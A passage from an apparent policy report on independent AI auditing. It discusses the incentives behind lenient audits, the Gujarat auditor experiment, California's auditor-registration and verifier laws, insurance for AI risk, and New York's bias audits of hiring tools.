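These measures are sensible for a market short of competent people. But a competent auditor can still have a reason to write a lenient report, and the roadmap's four barriers don't include the way clients choose and pay auditors.

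### What a harsh report costs the auditor

Suppose the lender pays its auditor £60,000 a year, and the auditor hopes to keep the work for seven more years, worth £420,000. A harsh report makes it 30 percentage points more likely that the lender will find another firm. On average, the harsh report then costs the auditor:

0.30 × £420,000 = £126,000

That is about twice this year's fee. A soft report also carries a risk, because the auditor would lose business if the truth came out. Suppose exposure would cost the firm £2 million, but only one soft report in a hundred ever comes to light:

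0.01 × £2,000,000 = £20,000

An auditor who cared only about money would write the soft report. Most auditors also care about doing the work properly, so these figures exaggerate the danger in any single case. But clients can get soft reports without corrupting anyone. If some honest auditors are stricter than others, and companies talk to three firms before hiring one, the lenient firms will tend to get the work and the strict ones will shrink.

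Evaluators who charge nothing are in a milder version of this position. They have no fee to lose if they offend a developer, but developers may stop inviting them. METR's investigators admitted having this in mind at OpenAI.

### Four more ways to lose independence

**Consultancy** gives an auditor more income to lose, even when the auditor, unlike the firm that wrote the bank's AI policy, would not be reviewing its own work. If the lender's auditor also earns £500,000 a year advising the lender on cloud software, a harsh audit could endanger £560,000 a year instead of £60,000.

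**A narrow scope** can keep even a completely honest auditor from finding problems. OpenAI, for example, fixed the dates that METR's investigators would cover. The auditor still reaches its own conclusions, but only about the question the client chose. Conflict-of-interest rules won't help, but a law or regulator that sets a minimum scope would.

**Job offers** affect the independence of the individual auditor rather than the firm. Someone testing a developer's safeguards may hope to work there a few months later. The skills shortage makes this worse, since AI companies want to hire the people who understand AI well enough to audit it, and can usually pay them more than an audit firm can.

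**Control over publication** lets a company show only the reports it likes. Suppose a weakly governed company commissions three separate audits, each with a 30% chance of missing the problem. The chance that at least one report is favourable is:

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%

If the company publishes that report and keeps the other two private, readers see a genuine audit by an honest firm, but they would also need to know that the other two exist.

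### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who reported on their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there to see what would happen if the plants no longer did so (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

A control group of plants continued to choose and pay their auditors. For the treatment group, the researchers changed several things at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could neither pick a lenient auditor nor reward one. Independent agencies re-checked a random selection of these auditors' work, and in the second year the auditors could also earn a bonus for accurate reports.

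The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Such clustering is suspicious even without knowing the true figures, because plants of different ages and sizes would not all pollute slightly less than the law allows.

Under the new rules, auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants received false reports of compliance. The auditors evidently already knew how to measure pollution. Plants in the treatment group also went on to pollute less, which matters more because truthful reports do little for the neighbours unless pollution falls.

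The imaginary figures for the lender's auditor help explain why such a scheme would work. Random assignment and central payment reduce the £126,000 cost of a harsh report to nothing, because the client has no future work to withhold. If re-checks raise the chance of exposure from 1% to 10%, a soft report costs the auditor £200,000 on average instead of £20,000. In this example, either change alone would make a harsh report less costly than a soft one. The experiment can't show whether one change would have been enough in Gujarat, since the plants in the treatment group got the whole package. A government that copied only the cheapest part might get a much smaller effect.

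### How far this carries over to AI

The incentive is the same in AI auditing, which is the strongest reason to take the experiment seriously. The experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who checked their work, and none of these changes is specific to pollution.

Checking the auditors would be harder, though. A second team can put another instrument in the chimney and compare its reading with a legal limit. Some AI audit work can be checked in a similar way, since anyone can look again at whether each of the lender's 59 changes has a signature dated before the release. But if the auditor concluded that the approval committee "challenges proposals adequately", a second auditor might honestly disagree, and a regulator could hardly punish the first one for that. Re-checks would work better with more precise criteria.

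Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. It could probably work for hiring tools or loan-scoring models. But only a few organisations have the skills to audit frontier developers, and the developer has to trust them with its secrets. An official choosing at random could easily send an auditor who didn't understand the system.

Gujarat's plants also had to meet a legal pollution limit. A company whose auditor truthfully reports weak AI governance may have broken no law. If so, any pressure to improve has to come from its board, customers or investors.

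The experiment covered one kind of audit in one state, but it provides much better evidence than exists for the payment arrangements in AI auditing. It also suggests that the randomised study Kim and colleagues wanted for their own framework is feasible.

### California registers its auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither requires companies to be audited. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, which the state's Government Operations Agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

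The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company has put in place for an AI system or model and needs in order to comply with state law. Lawmakers widened the definition from an earlier version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which covered only audits that a state statute required. No such requirement existed, the committee noted, so the register could have opened with no audits to regulate.

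The final wording appears to cover voluntary audits too. SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to follow its own published framework, so a firm hired to check the developer's compliance with that framework would probably need to register. A laboratory that only tested whether a model could help with a cyberattack probably would not, because it would be examining the model and not the company's controls. The Illinois audits concern another state's law, so the register wouldn't cover them unless the auditor also checked compliance with California law. The agency can issue regulations to settle such questions.

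AB 1405 deals with several of the threats to independence:

| Threat | Rule in AB 1405 | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The client pays | Reasonable pay for the audit is not in itself a conflict | The client can choose a lenient auditor and drop a strict one |
| Consultancy | No auditing of anything the auditor materially designed, built or ran for the client; no other relationship likely to impair independence | Unrelated consultancy, if it would not reasonably be expected to impair independence |
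| Narrow scope | The report must state its scope, anything left unassessed, and material gaps in evidence or access | The client can still agree a narrow scope |
| Job offers | Nobody may seek or accept a job with the client while working on its audit | The auditor can take the job as soon as the audit ends |
| Publication | The auditor gives the report to the client | The client can keep it private |

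An earlier draft of the bill would have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). Lawmakers dropped this rule, which would have reduced the temptation to please a future employer. They kept a rule that prevents people from reviewing their own recent work. It bars an audit firm from assigning anyone who, within the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for whatever the firm is auditing.

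Under the whistleblower rules, an audit firm may not stop its employees from telling the attorney general, the labour commissioner or the agency that the firm is breaking the act, or punish them for doing so. The rules could help expose a partner who orders junior staff to delete a finding, but they give no new protection to an employee of the client who wants to tell the auditor about a hidden AI system.

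To register, an auditor must list its services, its accreditations and the laws under which it audits, and supply a written procedure that names the standards it applies. It must keep its evidence for ten years. The agency publishes the registration details with a notice that the state does not endorse any auditor. There is no examination, so a buyer learns from the register only what a firm has declared about itself. The agency can investigate complaints and remove firms from the register, but the act doesn't provide for routine inspections.

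Licensed accountants must register too, but they satisfy the rules on reports and independence if they follow their own profession's standards. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. In 2025 the board had warned that the bill could create overlapping regulators and inconsistent audits. The exemption saves accountants from following two sets of rules, but two firms doing the same kind of audit may answer to different authorities.

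Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. For the July 2025 version, the agency estimated this cost at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered all of it, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a specialist firm with five employees might stop doing these audits.

### Verifiers that the state designates

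Senate Bill 813 requires the same agency to set out, by 1 January 2028, how an AI auditor can become an "independent verification organization" (IVO), a body that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and choosing how to measure them. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides for designating these bodies but does not make their assessments compulsory.

An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests, measures and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider the applicant's technical staff, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may take a market-rate fee from the company under assessment, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. This bars a company from paying more for a favourable report, but it doesn't remove the assessor's incentive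 to keep the client. The lender's auditor in the earlier calculation got £60,000 whether its report was harsh or soft, and still worried about losing the next seven years of work.

The agency can suspend or drop an IVO for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records or cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the act is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

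This bill is much weaker than its earlier versions. In 2025 it would have given companies a presumption against liability if a private body had certified their AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in June 2026, when it would instead have set up a state commission to write two tiers of standards, one for legal compliance and one for companies that did substantially better. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and both tiers. The state will therefore recognise organisations as expert verifiers without writing the standard they verify against.

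### The argument over the two laws

The California Chamber of Commerce had objected strongly to the commission, arguing that no seven people could know enough to oversee standards for health care, finance, transport and many other fields. The amendments met this objection. The chamber and other industry groups also opposed AB 1405, calling the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent". Before anyone relied on auditors, they wanted them to have recognised credentials, follow clear standards, owe a duty of confidentiality and face legal consequences for misconduct.

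Two weeks before the signing, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, set out its remaining objections to SB 813. It thought California should decide which uses of AI need outside verification before regulating the verifiers. It also objected that the bill did not require IVOs to have a minimum amount of experience, accreditation or independently validated methods, so a state designation could lend credibility to organisations of very different quality. It argued that the state should build on international standards instead of inventing its own scheme.

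The complaint about qualifications is justified, because the act lists what the agency must consider but sets no minimum. The requirements will depend on criteria the agency has yet to write. The association's worry about lawsuits also has some merit. Under the act, failure to follow a standard does not by itself create liability, but the act doesn't specify how a court should treat a company that never had an audit. Cautious companies may buy audits to help defend themselves in court, and companies that buy them mainly for that purpose have little reason to choose a strict auditor.

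The association is less convincing when it proposes impact assessments and risk management programmes as a substitute for audits. Both are useful, but the company carries them out itself, so they give outsiders no independent reason to believe the result.

Supporters reply that waiting for a mature profession would mean waiting indefinitely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that lawmakers had repeatedly proposed AI audits and enacted none, and concludes from the industry's letter that the obstacle was the lack of a framework for auditors. The committee is not neutral, since its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, wrote AB 1405. But its reasoning is sound, and New York's hiring law gives it some support, because auditors appeared once companies had to hire them. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen.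 Jerry McNerney's office, stresses that the SB 813 framework is voluntary and flexible, and says California had to act because Washington would not or could not.

Industry was less united than the letters suggest. OpenAI, a member of the Business Software Alliance, supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. If she is right, the register's weaknesses matter more than they seem to now, because later laws may direct companies to it.

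### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation of audit firms | Buyers can tell which firms a higher body has found competent and impartial | The client still chooses and pays |
| A professional body | Individual auditors have proven skills and a standing they can lose | Their employer still depends on the client |
| An overseer of auditors | Someone inspects finished audits and punishes bad ones | The client still chooses; the overseer needs expert staff |
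| Pooled funding | No single client can cut off the auditor's income | The client may still control access and scope |
| Assignment by a third party | The client can't shop for a lenient auditor | There must be enough suitable auditors; scope and publication need separate rules |

Accreditation and professional bodies mostly address who may audit. Britain is starting with a professional body, while the Business Software Alliance wants California to rely on established accreditation. Both can include rules on conflicts of interest, and an auditor with a professional standing to protect has some defence against a demanding client. But a voluntary code binds only those who sign it, so someone expelled from a British professional body for bad work could go on selling AI audits unless the law reserved the work for members. California's register does reserve some work, but it requires less proof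 of skill.

A body that oversees auditors would come closest to Gujarat's re-checks. The American model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Those companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board makes it more likely that a lenient report will be discovered.

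The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that two members of Congress released in June 2026, would create a similar system for frontier AI. A federal centre would license verification organisations, set their conflict-of-interest rules, receive their audit results and suspend those that broke the rules. Developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. Because the centre would see every result, it could also look for the kind of clustering that exposed Gujarat's auditors, such as one verifier whose clients always pass narrowly.

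In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government funding or a shared pool so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. If six developers paid into a pool and an independent board spent it, none of them could punish an evaluator by cancelling a contract. The evaluator would still depend on the industry, and the six companies could all ask for a smaller pool if they disliked strict evaluators. A compulsory levy would be harder for them to shrink. Anthropic's proposal also says that evaluators should generally be free to publish their concerns, apart from confidential information. This would make it harder for developers to suppress findings, which funding changes alone can't do.

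Having a third party assign the auditor is the deepest reform, because it takes away the client's choice. A pure lottery would be reckless for frontier developers, but a regulator could list the suitable evaluators for each company and pick from that list. Assignment and pooled funding work best together, because a developer that negotiated the fee could still use it to put pressure on a strict auditor, even if the regulator had chosen that auditor.

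The UK's planned measures and California's two laws focus on who may audit. Better qualifications would help in AI, where many auditors may be learning the job as they go, but the results from Gujarat suggest qualifications alone are unlikely to be enough.

The lender's board can act without waiting for a law. It can hire the auditor itself, so that the head of lending has no say, and offer a single three-year term at a fixed fee with no renewal, so that the auditor doesn't have the £420,000 of future work to lose. It can also pay a second firm to repeat 10 of the 59 checks, chosen at random after the first firm has signed its report. If the first firm had wrongly passed five changes that had no valid review, the second would have about a 62% chance of catching at least one of them.

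## How do companies weigh commercial value against data, reputational and compliance risk?

Companies compare what an AI system should earn with what a failure could cost, and they limit the losses they will risk. An outside audit is worth buying if it earns or saves the company more than it costs. That depends on how often the audit would catch a serious fault and on who would pay for a fault it missed.

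The lender now plans to use AI to read borrowers' bank transactions and offer some borrowers a larger loan. The head of lending wants to launch the product next month, but the risk officer wants an outside audit first.

### What assurance earns and costs

Assurance can bring in sales, because cautious buyers may refuse to deal with suppliers they cannot check. This matters more to the lender's suppliers than to the lender, since few borrowers ask to see a certificate. A supplier that hopes to sell its agent to 40 banks might spend 20 hours answering each bank's questions about security and AI, a total of 800 hours. It could answer most of those questions with one good report, which could also speed up each bank's approval. Assurance may also make insurance easier to get, and a company that catches faults early avoids some losses.

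In return, the company pays the auditor's fee, and its staff spend time finding records and answering questions. It also has to show outsiders material it would rather keep private. Delay can cost more than the fee. The lender expects its new product to be worth £4 million a year, or about £77,000 a week, so launching four weeks late would cost it about £300,000.

EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) polled 500 US technology leaders and found that 85% put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting of AI. These leaders may still do ordinary checks, since few companies could vet every system exhaustively. A more worrying finding is that 52% of department-level AI projects had no formal approval or oversight.

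Most evidence for the benefits comes from firms that sell assurance or advice. Schellman's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (2026) reports that 57% of respondents credited AI governance with better internal efficiency and 39% with greater customer trust. These are opinions about governance in general, not measured returns on an audit. Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) found that 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI reported revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still piloting. The firm gives much of the credit to governance, but the survey compared different companies at one time, and a company whose AI makes money can also afford better governance.

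### Data: three ways to be exposed

The lender could leak borrowers' data or use it unlawfully, whether or not it hires an auditor. Leaks are apparently common. In EY's poll, 45% of technology executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year, though the figure does not separate the two. In an ISACA poll, only 39% of respondents were completely or fairly confident in their organisation's data governance around AI.

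Unlawful use of data is harder to notice because the product may still work as intended. For example, thousands of borrowers might let a lender read their transactions to check that they can afford an existing loan, but not to sell them another. A model trained on those records could accurately predict who will accept a larger loan, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem. If the lender found the problem before launch, it could remove the records and retrain the model. After launch, it might also have to compensate borrowers, pay a fine and withdraw the product.

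The audit creates a third exposure, because bank transactions can reveal a person's illnesses, religion or affairs, and the auditor could also leak this information. However, to check permissions, the auditor needs only a list of the borrowers in the training data and a record of what each one agreed to. The lender can replace names with codes and have the auditor work on the lender's own computers, much as some frontier developers do with evaluators. The auditor should choose the sample before the lender removes the names. Otherwise, the lender could also remove records that would damage its reputation.

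### Reputation: the report nobody sees

A bad report can frighten customers even if the company fixes the fault within a week, though a good one can reassure them. To compare this risk with the product's value, the lender needs a rough estimate of the loss. If it has 100,000 borrowers who each bring in £80 a year, and bad publicity drives away 3% of them, it loses £240,000 a year. The 3% is a guess, so the board should also see the total at 1% and 10%. Some companies sell software for such estimates. Inspired Assurance (2026), which has a partnership with one of them, says the figures inform judgement but do not predict outcomes with certainty.

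Customers who knew about an audit could treat silence as bad news, but they usually don't know, so the lender will be tempted to publish only good results. It can give up this option by announcing the auditor, the scope and a publication date before the work starts. The announcement would make a good result more believable because the lender takes a risk by making it. If the result is bad, the lender can publish the finding with its repair plan and the date of the follow-up test.

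A company that exaggerates a favorable audit report risks a shareholder lawsuit. Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog about insurance, lists class actions in which shareholders accuse companies of misleading statements about AI, including one against Innodata. If the lender told investors that auditors had "proved" its AI safe when they had tested only the data permissions for one product, it would expose itself to the same accusation.

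### Compliance: once the company knows

Once an auditor tells a lender that it lacks permission to use some of its data, the lender can no longer claim that it didn't know. When setting a fine under UK data protection law, the regulator considers whether the breach was intentional or negligent and what the organisation did to limit the harm. The audit finding can therefore count in favour of a lender that fixes the flaw and against one that launches its AI system anyway. If the auditor discovers a past leak, the lender may have only 72 hours to report it.

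Opponents in a lawsuit may also demand the report. Mobley v. Workday, an American class action, concerns alleged bias in hiring software. In a case like that, the claimants' lawyers would want to see any audit from which the company had learned that the software's results differed between groups.

Skipping an audit leaves any flaws in a lender's AI system in place, and if a borrower or a former employee finds one first, the lender will have to explain why it never checked. Some managers still conclude that skipping the audit is safer. A better precaution is to decide before the audit who will respond to findings, and to set aside money for repairs. Managers who reject a finding should record their reasons at the time.

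Companies sometimes try to keep findings out of court through legal privilege, the right to withhold certain confidential communications. In England, privilege protects communications between a client and its lawyers for the purpose of legal advice, and it can protect documents that a company creates mainly for a lawsuit it reasonably expects. Sending a lawyer a copy of a routine audit does not make the audit privileged. Privilege also does not protect the underlying facts, so the lender might withhold its lawyer's opinion on the data permissions but still have to hand over the records of what borrowers agreed to.

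Hiring the examiner through a lawyer may not keep the findings private. In 2020, an American court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on its data breach, although the bank's lawyers had directed the work. The court found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the threat of a lawsuit.

Privilege also makes a report much less useful as assurance. The company has to keep the report confidential to preserve privilege, and may lose it by showing customers the flattering parts. A customer who hears only that "our lawyers have reviewed it" cannot check what the lawyers asked or found. The lender could instead have its lawyers investigate a particular suspected breach in confidence, and have an auditor examine the controls and write a report for others to read. If the lender used privilege to withhold records that the audit needed, the auditor would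 have to disclose any resulting gap in evidence.

### Should the lender pay for the audit?

A lender's risk officer estimates a 10% chance that a new product has a hidden data flaw, which would cost £15 million if discovered after launch. An audit would cost £0.2 million in fees and £0.3 million in delay, and would have a 70% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The lender could then repair it for £0.5 million.

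Without the audit, the lender's expected value for the first year is:

£4m − (10% × £15m) = £2.5m

With the audit, the lender pays £0.5 million for certain. There is a 7% chance that it will also pay for a repair, and a 3% chance that the auditor will miss the flaw:

£4m − £0.5m − (7% × £0.5m) − (3% × £15m) = £3.015m

The audit therefore raises the expected value by £515,000, because catching a flaw saves £14.5 million. The head of lending might still call it a waste, since most of the time the lender would spend half a million pounds and learn that nothing was wrong.

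The lender can also work out how good the auditor needs to be. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, a perfect audit would save 10% of £14.5 million, or £1.45 million on average. The audit costs £0.5 million, so it pays for itself if it catches more than about 34% of such flaws. At a 70% detection rate, it stops paying for itself if the chance of a flaw falls below about 5%. Because the decision depends on this estimate, the head of lending, who wants to launch, should not be the only person making it.

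### When others bear the loss

So far the lender has borne the whole £15 million loss. Suppose instead that the lender would bear only £5 million, and the rest would fall on borrowers who never found out what had happened or could not afford to sue. The lender's expected value would then be £3.5 million without the audit and £3.315 million with it, so the audit would leave the lender £185,000 worse off on average. Even a perfect audit would cost the lender £500,000 and save it only £450,000 on average.

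Society would still gain £515,000 from the audit, because the borrowers' losses count as well as the lender's. A rational lender acting only in its own interest would skip it. Lawmakers can change that by requiring the audit or by making the lender pay for more of the damage. With these figures, the lender would want the audit once its own share of the loss exceeded about £7.6 million.

The same problem arises between the lender and its suppliers. *Gallagher Re*, an article about a report by that reinsurance broker, notes that suppliers often cap their liability, which leaves the companies that use their AI exposed to claims from others. A supplier that would pay very little after a failure has little reason to buy a thorough audit, so the lender may have to require one in the contract.

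### What the calculation omits

The auditor might also report a flaw that doesn't exist. If this happened with 10% of sound products and the lender spent £0.5 million on each needless repair, the average cost would be only £45,000. But if managers cancelled any product that the auditor flagged, the lender would do slightly worse with the audit than without it. The auditor and the product team therefore need time to check a finding before anyone acts on it.

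In the expected value calculation, a 10% chance of losing £15 million also counts the same as a certain loss of £1.5 million. The lender could easily survive losing £1.5 million, but losing £15 million might bankrupt it, so the audit is worth more than the calculated figure. The audit is also worth more if the lender learns something that improves its other products or helps it win over a cautious business partner. It is worth less to the extent that the auditor might leak data, or a competitor might use the four-week delay to sign up the lender's best customers for several years.

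The 70% detection rate is invented, and a real board would struggle to find a reliable figure. The calculation still helps a board see which guesses matter most, but the board should not rely on it alone when deciding on a product that could ruin the company.

### Limits that a profit cannot buy

Boards handle this trade-off by setting a risk appetite, the amount and kinds of risk they will accept in pursuit of the company's aims. Brandi Thomas, who chairs the audit committees of two American companies, recommends separate risk tolerances for AI in products that customers use and AI in the back office. Thomas (2026), in *The boardroom wants answers on AI. Are you ready?*, says that confusing the two is a common and costly mistake. The lender might reasonably accept errors from an email sorter that it would never accept in a loan offer.

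For the new product, the lender's board could rule out the knowing use of data without permission, however profitable. It could also decide that it won't launch if the chance of a hidden £15 million flaw is above 1%. A clean audit would not be enough to satisfy this second limit. Leaving false alarms aside, the auditor finds nothing in 93% of cases, and in 3% there is a flaw that the auditor has missed:

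3% ÷ 93% ≈ 3.2%

A second team with the same 70% detection rate would cut this to just under 1%, provided it did not miss flaws for the same reasons as the first. If the second team worked alongside the first, it would add £0.2 million in fees and save about £0.3 million on average. If it started after the first and delayed the launch by another four weeks, it would cost more than it saved. A board that cared only about expected value would then decline the second team, but one with a 1% limit would have to pay for it, find a cheaper test or drop the product.

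The board should then turn its limits into conditions for launch. For example, it could require the lender to fix every urgent finding, have the auditor repeat the test, and always have someone on duty with permission to switch the product off. The lender might first offer the product to 5% of borrowers, so that a missed flaw would affect fewer people.

Before launch, while nobody has yet earned a bonus from the product, the board also needs to set the conditions for pausing it. The lender could pause it after any confirmed use of data without permission, or if more than 1% of sampled offers in a week broke its affordability rules. Only the risk officer could restart it. If managers may waive a condition, the board should see each waiver and the reason for it.

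Companies rarely publish limits like these, but some have announced conditions that an outsider set. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, got insurance for them in February 2026. To qualify, it needed an AIUC-1 certificate, for which testers put its agents through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. ElevenLabs (2026) expects the certificate and insurance to make businesses confident enough to use its agents more widely, so it hopes to gain sales as well as protection.

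This is a documented case of a company using an outside check to make an AI product insurable. It does not show that ElevenLabs would have stopped selling the agents if they had failed the check, since customers had already deployed more than three million. The announcement does not give the cover's price, limits or exclusions. It also says that the tests "proved the robustness" of the product, which no set of simulations can do.

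### What insurers will and won't cover

An insurer can give a company a reason to buy an audit that it would otherwise skip. For the lender that would bear only £5 million of the loss, the audit costs £185,000 more than it saves. If an insurer had agreed to pay the other £10 million, the audit would also reduce the insurer's expected payments by £700,000. Both would gain if the insurer lowered the premium by any amount between those two figures. If the £10 million fell on uninsured borrowers instead, the lender would get no such discount.

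Rune Kvist, a co-founder of the company behind AIUC-1, compares such a discount to cheaper car insurance for drivers whose cars have airbags (Fortune, 2025). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) advises insurers to consider which standards a customer has passed an audit against and to use test scores when they set prices. Trout works for the same company as Kvist, and some of the other contributors work for insurers, so they have an interest in the idea. Insurers do have some reason to want strict tests, because they have to pay claims if they cover bad agents. But any discount is a guess until someone shows that certified companies make fewer claims.

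Insurers have little experience with AI losses. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which companies that merely use AI barely appear. This doesn't show that the lender's own risk is small, because companies may settle complaints quietly. *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* (IAPP) reports early signs that insurers look at a company's AI practices before offering cover, but people in the industry expect standard approaches to take some time.

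Many companies depend on "silent" insurance cover from older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Trout and colleagues think most of insurers' exposure to advanced AI is silent. They also point out that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their cover. Since January 2026 they have been able to add three optional generative AI exclusions to American general liability policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is unrelated to the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001, wrote the exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. By mid-2026, a review of state filings had found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states, according to *ISO's generative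 AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). Despite the article's title, the review counted filings, not policies. In July, an executive who had helped write the exclusions told Insurance Journal (2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. The exclusion applies to the use and development of AI, and even to a company's own AI policies and procedures. If shareholders sued the lender's directors for governing AI badly, a policy with this exclusion might not pay. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

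Other insurers now offer explicit cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that some insurers advertise cover for a model's declining performance, and others for false answers or deepfakes. The study relies on insurers' public statements rather than what they would pay, so it probably overcounts the threats covered. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, explains that cyber insurance usually pays after a security incident or a personal data breach. Such insurance would probably not help the lender if its agent simply quoted borrowers the wrong interest rate.

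The lender should therefore read its policies before it counts on insurance to cover part of a loss. Large buyers can also require their suppliers to be insured. Brundage and colleagues want governments to buy from frontier developers only if the developers have explicit insurance for AI risks. Insurers would then have a strong reason to examine those developers, but a developer that could not get insurance at any price might lose the sale through no fault of its own.

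### Are companies ready for an audit?

Several surveys in 2026 asked managers whether their AI governance would pass an audit. Schellman, which sells such audits, commissioned a survey of 525 professionals at American companies with at least 500 employees and $100 million in revenue. Grant Thornton, which sells audit and advisory services, surveyed 950 senior leaders and reported separately on the 50 bankers among them in *Banking insights* (2026). EY (2026), which also sells assurance, found that controls were not keeping pace with the spread of AI. It surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at American public companies worth more than $1 billion (Neely, 2026, *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*).

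| Survey | What respondents stated | What they had in place or tested |
|---|---|---|
| Schellman, 525 professionals | 74% believed they could pass an AI compliance audit today | 44% had incident procedures specific to AI |
| Grant Thornton, 950 leaders | 78% lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit within 90 days | 20% had a tested plan for AI incidents |
| Grant Thornton, 50 bankers | 18% were fully confident of passing | Banks were the likeliest of ten industries to call their controls untested |
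| EY, 202 decision-makers | 98% had a formal AI governance policy | 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems |

The first two rows can differ without contradicting each other because Schellman asked whether people thought they could pass, Grant Thornton counted only those who were very confident, and the respondents came from different groups. Schellman's headline was that 74% of companies say they are ready and only 27% "actually are". The 27% is the share who called their own governance fully mature, so it is also an opinion, not an audit result. The 18% figure for bankers represents nine people.

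None of these surveys involved an audit, so they can't show how many companies would pass one. The closest evidence comes from EY's survey, in which 92% of respondents whose companies had put AI through formal assurance reviews said the reviews had found problems. Companies may have reviewed the systems that worried them most, and the problems may have been small, but the figure is a reason to doubt the confidence of companies that have never reviewed their AI.

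The surveys are better evidence about how companies make decisions. Grant Thornton found that three in four boards had approved major AI investments, while 48% had set no expectations for governing AI. In EY's survey, 47% admitted that their company had bypassed its governance to meet a deadline. Nearly all of these companies had a policy, so the lender's directors would learn little by asking whether the lender has one. They could instead ask for a list of every launch that went ahead before its checks were finished, with the name of the person who allowed it.

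## Have outside audits found problems and changed conduct?

Outside audits have found many problems, but there is little evidence that they changed companies' conduct. Audits of AI governance as a whole are too new to have much of a record. The longest records come from New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, the European Union's audits of large online platforms, and the privacy assessments that an American regulator imposed on Facebook. Each covers only part of what a governance audit would examine, and in each the company picks and pays the examiner.

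### Bias audits in New York

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The penalty for a breach can reach $1,500 a day.

The auditor works out what share of each sex and ethnic group the tool selects, and divides it by the share for the most successful group. The result is called the impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply to the lender for jobs, and the recruiter's AI tool puts 60 of the men and 54 of the women through to interview:

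Men: 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

Women: 54 ÷ 200 = 27%, so their impact ratio is 27 ÷ 30 = 0.9

As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although the figure might later be used in a discrimination lawsuit under another law.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

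In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits of 391 employers as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates (Wright and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024).

Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit, but the study can't show that the other 253 were breaking the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way. Employers judge for themselves whether they do any of these things. If only the 14 used a covered tool, compliance was 100%, but if 80 did, it was below 18%. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases like this, where outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't. When the researchers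 wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

There are better grounds for suspecting that some employers hid bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, score below that. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had already taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. An employer's lawyers might well advise against posting bad results, because a discrimination case can cost far more than the penalty for a year's breach, which Wright and colleagues calculate is at most $547,500.

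### What the published audits measured

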